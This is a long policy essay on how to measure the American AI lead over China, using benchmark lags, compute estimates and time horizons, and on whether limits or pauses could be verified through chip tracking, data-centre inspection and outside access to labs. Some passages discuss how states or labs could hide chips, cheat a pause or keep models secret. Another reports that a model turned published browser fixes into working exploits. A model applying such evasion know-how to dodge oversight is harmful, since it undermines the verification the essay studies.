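A government with a limited goal has to know whether it has met that goal. In 2026, researchers estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was two to eight months behind the best American models, depending on the tests they used. Estimates of compute also have wide margins of error, but the American advantage in compute is so large that the errors matter less.

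### Counting back from a score

To measure a lead in months, an analyst takes the score of the follower's best model on a set of tests and finds the day when one of the leader's models first scored at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December the best of these was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337 on an index for comparing models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind.

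The result depends on which date the analyst uses. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days, and it has grown by a day every day since. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, which gives a lag of 52 days. A government that required a lead of at least three months would have found it too short in early November and long enough in early December, although neither Kimi nor Fable 5.1 had changed.

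A lag in months also leaves out how many points ahead the leader is now. The best American model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. If it had scored 500, Kimi would still have been 93 days behind.

### What the estimates compare

CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares the best publicly released models from each country. On 1 May it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. CAISI borrowed its method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

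1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its published scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance.

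Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its general index. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch in October, reported that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two slightly older Chinese models lagged by four to seven months and that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

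| Estimate | Follower | Leader | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Best public American models | Five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Best closed models | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | Best closed models | General index | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
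| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best public closed models | General index | About 3 months |

CAISI and Raschka used different tests, so the drop from eight months in May to three in December doesn't show that China caught up by five months. A lag in open-weight models is also not always a lag between countries. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so China led the United States in open-weight models by about three months. For the twelve days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights, a comparison of open-weight models would have left out one of China's best models.

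### Why the tests disagree

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro is level with American models released about two months earlier, whereas CAISI estimates a gap of eight months. Sampling error can't explain the difference. CAISI gives DeepSeek's score a margin of 28 points either way, and American models had gained about 460 points in those eight months, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress.

The choice of tests matters much more. On a 2024 university mathematics contest, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent, which is too close to a perfect score to show which model is better. On CAISI's unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, similarly found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind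 on private ones.

Developers can tune a model for public tests, and the questions can end up in its training data, so private tests are probably the better guide. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results, so it is harder to accuse the agency of picking tests on which DeepSeek did badly. But CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, and outsiders can't repeat private tests.

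A general score can also hide a large weakness. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind at its release by Raschka's method. That July, CAISI and AISI tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether models can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent.

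Some tests are flawed. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch reviewed eight in October, verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. Even good tests become less useful as models improve. To follow the gap over several years, the research firm SemiAnalysis scores models relative to the best result of their own era. This shows whether open models are getting closer to the leaders, but not how many months behind they are.

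### Estimating compute

China doesn't publish a count of its AI chips, so analysts estimate the number from sales, factory output and satellite images. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch. They identified the cooling equipment on satellite images, estimated how much heat it could remove, and from that worked out how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts.

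Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips would fill the buildings, assuming that chips take four months to get from sale to use. One building did not seem to be running yet, and they estimated that the others held 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together have about as much compute as 81,000 Nvidia H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. The 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, so even if the Colossus figure is exactly right, the ratio could be anywhere from 8 to 31.

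Forecasts of compute production multiply the number of chips a company will make by the performance of each chip. Using this method, Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much compute as Huawei. Epoch rates Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 3.3 times the performance of Huawei's 910C. If the two companies made only these chips, Nvidia would be making between seven and eight times as many chips as Huawei.

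The number of chips is the harder part to forecast. McGuire's and CNAS's figures for Chinese production in 2026 nearly match, but CNAS averaged two very different forecasts, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also overstates the gap between the countries, because China has other sources of chips and Nvidia sells to the whole world. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Parrack's estimate was nine to one.

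The sales figures and satellite images of China don't cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented compute at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s would be twelve times the estimate for Horinger and would exceed the combined computing power of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March, about 690,000 H100s on Epoch's figures. The November rule on remote access could make the forecast for 2027 much too high.

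Converting these compute ratios into time makes them comparable with a three-month lag in models. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI compute added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If total compute in both countries grows at that rate, a country with a seventh as much is a little over two years behind. The United States would therefore fall short of a twelve-month floor if the lead were measured by Kimi's lag, but would clear it easily if the lead were measured by compute.

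### What a month is worth

Even if a lead could be measured perfectly in months, a given number of months would not correspond to a fixed amount of capability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

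If the time horizon doubles every *D* months, a lead of *L* months means the leader's models can complete tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. A six-month lead is a factor of 1.8 if the doubling time is seven months, and 3.2 if it is 3.6 months.

Suppose a government set a twelve-month floor for its lead when the doubling time was seven months, so that the floor meant a ratio of about 3.3 between its models and its rival's. If the doubling time then fell to 3.6 months in both countries and the ratio stayed the same, the lead would shrink to just over six months, and officials would think they had lost half of it. If they instead kept the lead at twelve months, the ratio would rise to ten, far more than the original goal required.

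Which of these the government should hold constant depends on what the lead is for. If the purpose is to give power companies time to repair their software, the government should measure the lead in months, at least until AI speeds up the repairs. If the government wants its analysts or weapons designers to have better tools than the rival's, the ratio matters more.

The ratio is also an imperfect measure, because equal ratios can represent unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Almost all of the irregularity was in tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so it affects the historical trend more than comparisons between today's best models.

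The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. An error of that size would put the factor for a six-month lead between 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons of individual models were less certain and could all be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but comparing two models cancels out any error that affects them equally.

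Saturated tests cause errors that don't cancel. In January METR revised its tasks, and the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. By March the revised tasks were too easy to measure a newer model precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval covers about thirteen months of progress, more than twice a six-month minimum lead.

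### Secret models, copying and theft

Public comparisons date a capability from a model's release, but the developer may have had it for months. Suppose an American lab releases a model three months before a Chinese lab releases a comparable one. If the American lab finished its model five months before release and the Chinese lab finished one month before, the true American lead is seven months. If the delays are reversed, China is ahead by one month.

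Governments can ask their own companies about unreleased models, but the public can learn little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR did publish its conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

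When a Chinese model is trained on American models' answers, its score is a poor guide to how fast Chinese labs would advance without copying. The model may still be as capable as its score suggests, unless the copied answers helped mainly with the kinds of question on the test. In November American officials and companies moved to cut off smuggled chips, rented chips and copied answers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter essay, describes the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote only that the lag might reach nine months. Raschka's December figure was still about three months, though only new models from both countries would show the effect of the restrictions.

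Theft could suddenly make every public estimate of the lead wrong. A government that stole an American model would have no reason to release it, so the measured lead would stay the same while the real one disappeared. Better tests can't solve this problem, so the US government would have to look for signs of a break-in at American labs.

### False alarms at a floor

Suppose the true lead is seven months, the floor is six, and the measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two months. The country is above its floor, but 31 percent of readings will be below it. If the government takes four independent readings a year, it has a 77 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If the true lead is instead five months, 31 percent of readings will be above six and falsely reassure the government.

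An error of two months is a realistic assumption, given the spread of estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If officials treat the floor as a reference point, false alarms could also push them into risky policies. The same error would do less harm at an eighteen-month ceiling, because a government that mistakenly stopped widening its lead at seventeen months could start again after the next reading.

One remedy is a band, in which officials investigate when a reading falls below six months but impose new measures only when it falls below four. They could also wait for two low readings in a row, or average several. The table shows how often each rule would trigger new measures, assuming the errors are independent.

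| Rule for acting | True lead of 7 months (false alarm) | True lead of 5 months (correct alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| One reading below 6 | 31% | 69% |
| One reading below 4 | 7% | 31% |
| Two readings in a row below 6 | 10% | 48% |
| Average of four readings below 6 | 16% | 84% |

The band and the two-reading rule reduce false alarms but miss more real shortfalls. Averaging four readings reduces both errors, but if readings come once a quarter, the lead could change a good deal before the fourth arrives. A government could instead run four different sets of tests at the same time and average the results.

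Averaging works only if the tests go wrong for different reasons. If Chinese developers have tuned their models for all four, the average will be wrong in the same direction as the individual tests. If 1.5 months of the two-month error is common to every test, averaging four readings reduces false alarms only from 31 to 27 percent. A useful set of indicators would include private tests, general and cybersecurity scores, and the compute ratio, which test-tuning can't affect. Officials should also compare readings from the same point in the release cycle, or use an average over many months as Epoch does, so that the lag doesn't seem to grow just because no new Chinese model has come out.

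With measurements as good as those of 2026, a government could probably distinguish a three-month lead from a twelve-month lead, but not a six-month lead from a seven-month one. It could also distinguish a compute ratio of three to one from a ratio of twelve to one, and could set its goals in similarly broad terms.

It would also need to test what the follower can do, however large the gap. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but users had not yet received. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A longer American lead would not have protected those users, but faster delivery of the fixes would have.

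## Could a rival check or believe a limited goal?

A government can adopt a limited goal in private and save whatever it would have spent on a wider lead. But the goal will change China's behaviour only if Chinese officials can check it or have some other reason to believe it. Washington might want to convince them that it has set a limit on its lead and isn't trying to exceed that limit. If the two countries instead agreed to slow down together, each would want proof that the other had done so.

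### Why a ceiling is harder to check than a slowdown

A slowdown agreement can forbid particular acts, such as training a model above a certain size, and inspectors can look for them, as the naval powers could count one another's battleships after 1922. A ceiling on a country's lead instead limits what its government is trying to do. Suppose the United States announces a ceiling of eighteen months and then helps pay for a new data centre. The data centre might run hospital software or train a model that widens the lead, and nobody can tell from the building which the government wanted. A new export control is just as ambiguous, since it could widen the lead or only stop smugglers from narrowing it.

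An eighteen-month ceiling on its lead would also not yet constrain the United States. The lead is now about six months, so the United States could triple it without breaking its promise, and Beijing would not find out until then whether the promise was sincere.

Even after reaching its ceiling, a government could quickly start widening its lead again. By Parrack's figures, a leading American lab could keep pace with its Chinese counterpart using about 29 percent of its own compute. The rest might serve customers or support safety research, but as Gan points out, all these uses draw on the same chips, so the lab could switch those chips back to building stronger models. At full speed it would gain about 0.9 months of lead every month, and a lead of eighteen months would reach twenty-four in less than seven months. A Chinese inspector who confirmed the American pace would therefore learn little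 about what it would be a few months later.

Spare compute would also be a danger under a mutual slowdown, but an agreement could put the spare chips under inspection or limit their number, whereas a ceiling that one country declares by itself does neither.

### What inspectors could examine

| What to inspect | What it would show | What it would miss | State of the method in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
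| Chip production and sales | How much compute each country adds | Smuggled chips, and Chinese-made chips unless China admits inspectors | Analysts estimate totals, and several treaty proposals include a register of chips |
| Data-centre buildings and power | Where the large sites are and roughly how big | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Analysts already do this with satellite images |
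| Use of compute inside data centres | How much goes to research and how much to customers | Work on chips outside the monitored sites | Mostly proposals, some of them not ready to use |
| Unreleased models and research | What a lab can do before the public knows | Secret projects, and labs that refuse entry | METR has tried it at American companies, with their consent |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre, because so few companies make the essential parts. TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. However, China now makes many of its own chips,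 so it would have to open its factories to inspectors as well. The study covers only whether the methods could work technically, not whether governments would allow them.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s. A country that wanted to hide 50,000 H100s could spread them over six smaller sites, but would then have trouble using them all for one training run.

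How much hidden chips matter depends on the goal. Fifty thousand of them would barely change a compute ratio between countries that own millions, but could easily be enough to violate a ban on training a dangerous model. That danger grows as developers learn to train such models with less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an inspection system to fail.

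Inspectors can find a chip without learning what it is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) notes that compute has many more civilian uses than the material for nuclear bombs. It proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster of chips, without relying on a processor that both countries trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from these records whether the activity broke the rules. Other proposals include cameras, measurements of power use, and rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match.

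Inspectors might also have to watch researchers, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including protected whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher warns that some are not ready and that others may prove undesirable. Search warrants are also of little use to a foreign government unless local courts cooperate.

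### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is a good test of outside access to a frontier lab. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay METR.

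The access mattered because much of the evidence for faster progress came from unreleased models. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that capability had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. A rival who watched only public releases could have made the same mistake.

Access also let METR check what the company had told the public. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put its central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the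 models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

The measurements were still imprecise. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If a treaty had limited Anthropic to 1.5 times its earlier pace, an inspector using these scores alone could not have been sure that the company had broken the limit.

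Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed details including estimates of algorithmic progress, bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose when they depended on evidence it couldn't publish. The larger gap was in compute. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capability and safety research, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway. An agreement to slow down would depend on such checks, so it could not let companies cancel them.

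A treaty could copy part of the arrangement. Inspectors would see everything but report only whether a country had complied, which would protect commercial and military secrets. Both governments would have to trust the inspectors, though, and Beijing has little reason to trust METR, an American organisation whose listed partners in its trial risk assessments are all American companies. METR has also disclosed that one member of its Anthropic team declined a job offer from the company, and that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

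Beijing would find a joint American and Chinese team easier to believe. But Anthropic made its redactions to keep rivals from learning how to speed up their own work, and it would have far more reason to worry about that if the team included Chinese officials.

### How much time a lead buys

Inspection is useful only if it finds a breach while there is still time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leader and a follower that agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while continuing safety research. If the follower secretly starts again, the leader stays in front only if

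min(*D* + *ℓ*, *R*) < *T*.

Here *D* is the time it takes to detect the breach, *ℓ* is the time the leader needs to restart its own programme, and *R* is the time left until the pause ends anyway. *T* is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen position. When much of the pause remains, the condition is that detection and response together take less time than catching up. A lead gives the leader time to detect and respond because the follower has to close the gap before it can get ahead.

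In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up. It owes 81 percent of its initial progress to learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer. If its own research moves at a constant speed, and copying initially contributes *u* times as much as that research, the catch-up time is the lead multiplied by

(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

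With *u* = 4, a six-month lead gives about twelve months. It gives a little over eight if copying and research contribute equally, and only six without copying.

The gap between the models stays the same during the pause, but the catch-up time shrinks because both countries keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. A secret programme that starts two years into the pause can therefore do its own research four times as fast as one that starts on the first day.

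| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Average months to detection needed for deterrence | Is the agreement still worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | No |

The third column can be longer than the second because even a modest chance of detection may deter cheating. In the example, a country gets 2.5 points if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if its rival catches it in time and restarts the race. A 32 percent chance of being caught makes cheating no better than complying. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so a cautious government would probably want much stricter inspection.

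Stricter inspection costs more, and at some point both countries would rather race than pay for it. On Gan's figures, this happens after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If the leader needs two months to restart, it happens after 10.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to at least month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

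A fixed inspection schedule could become too slow even with unlimited funding. Suppose inspectors report every six months and always catch a breach in their next report, and the leader then takes two months to restart. The leader could therefore take up to eight months to restart after a breach, which is soon enough a year into the pause but too late six months after that. An agreement could require more frequent reports over time.

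The payoffs and costs are illustrative, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. The example also treats being overtaken, even temporarily, as a decisive loss. In the same model, a follower that cheats from the first day and faces no response for 36 months still reaches AI that surpasses human scientists after the leader does, because the leader's research is much faster once it restarts. If all that mattered was who got there first, cheating would be much less attractive.

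The window shrinks because compute keeps growing, so an agreement that stopped both countries from adding chips would largely remove the problem. Tracking new chips would then help even if inspectors couldn't see what the existing ones were doing.

Gan's model partly supports seeking a lead before bargaining. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and no need to copy erases a six-month lead in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at the original inspection cost. But a lead can also make the follower less willing to comply. If the leader expected 60 percent of control over AI after an open race, instead of 50, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the agreement would last only 2.9 months.

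### Models that nobody outside has seen

A company can also cheat by improving its models without releasing them. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the best model on the market gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

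Suppose the safe pace is a fraction *g* of full speed and each new model stays hidden for *L* months. A company that secretly works at full speed gains a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) months of full-speed work before its rival notices. If the safe pace is half of full speed, a six-month delay allows a hidden lead of three months, and a twelve-month delay allows one of six months. A longer gap between internal and public capabilities therefore makes breaking the arrangement more attractive.

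The delay affects the outcome only when the risk of disaster is in a middle range. There, the companies can sustain a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. When the risk is lower, they race however short the delay is, and when it is higher, they can sustain a safe pace however long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies, such as METR's staff, could shorten the delay. They designed the model for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

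Their model may understate the problem. In it, a hidden AI system brings no profit and no danger until its release, whereas real labs use unreleased systems to speed up research. A secret lead could therefore grow by itself, and an accident could happen before anyone outside the lab knew the system existed.

### Would China agree to stay second?

In a September article in the state-run Global Times, Qi collected Chinese reactions to Amodei's call for a slowdown. The experts saw little difference between the executives who wanted to slow down and the officials who refused, because both groups seemed to them to want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming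 lead. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, warned against fear-mongering and confrontation.

A state newspaper chose these comments, so they are better evidence of Beijing's public position than of what its negotiators might accept. The suspicion in the comments has some basis, since Amodei asked for measures that would widen the American lead.

China's answer would probably depend on what it expected to happen without an agreement. If its leaders thought America's compute would keep widening its lead, they might welcome a freeze. If they thought they were catching up, a freeze would take away their chance of first place. Qi cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at only 2.7 percent. An official who believed that figure would have little reason to accept a permanent gap of six months, let alone eighteen.

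The floor in a sufficient-lead goal is harder for China to accept than the ceiling, because the floor means the United States will act whenever China comes too close, while the ceiling requires nothing of China. A capability standard would cause less offence, because the United States could meet it without China being second. But it would not reassure Beijing about how far ahead the United States meant to get unless it came with a ceiling.

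### What a declared limit could still do

Beijing would have more reason to believe in a ceiling if it required the United States to give something up immediately. For example, Washington could promise to keep its compute advantage over China to no more than eight to one. Rhodium Group thought tighter controls could raise that ratio to twelve to one in 2027. Washington could still pursue smugglers, but it would have to license exports of enough older chips to keep the ratio near eight to one. Chinese officials could see whether the rules and licences matched the promise, even if nobody could measure the ratio exactly.

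American policy on chip sales has changed so often since 2025 that a rival would have little reason to believe a declaration alone. A law would be more credible than a president's statement, but in early December Congress was preparing to tighten the controls.

The two governments could instead begin with small steps that the other side can see, each continuing only if the other responded. They already have a hotline for AI incidents. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted in September that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting. Next, each could let outside evaluators test one leading lab's unreleased models and publish a short conclusion. Small steps would also limit the problem Powell describes, because neither country could change the balance of power by breaking one promise.

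Washington could also publish conditions for easing its controls. For example, it could license more remote access for Chinese companies that let inspectors see how they use the chips. If a company broke the terms, the data centre could cut off its access, whereas Washington can't recall a chip already in China. Chinese companies might refuse, since Triolo expected Beijing to stop them even from disclosing their customers under the H200 rule. They would be more likely to agree if American labs accepted similar inspections.
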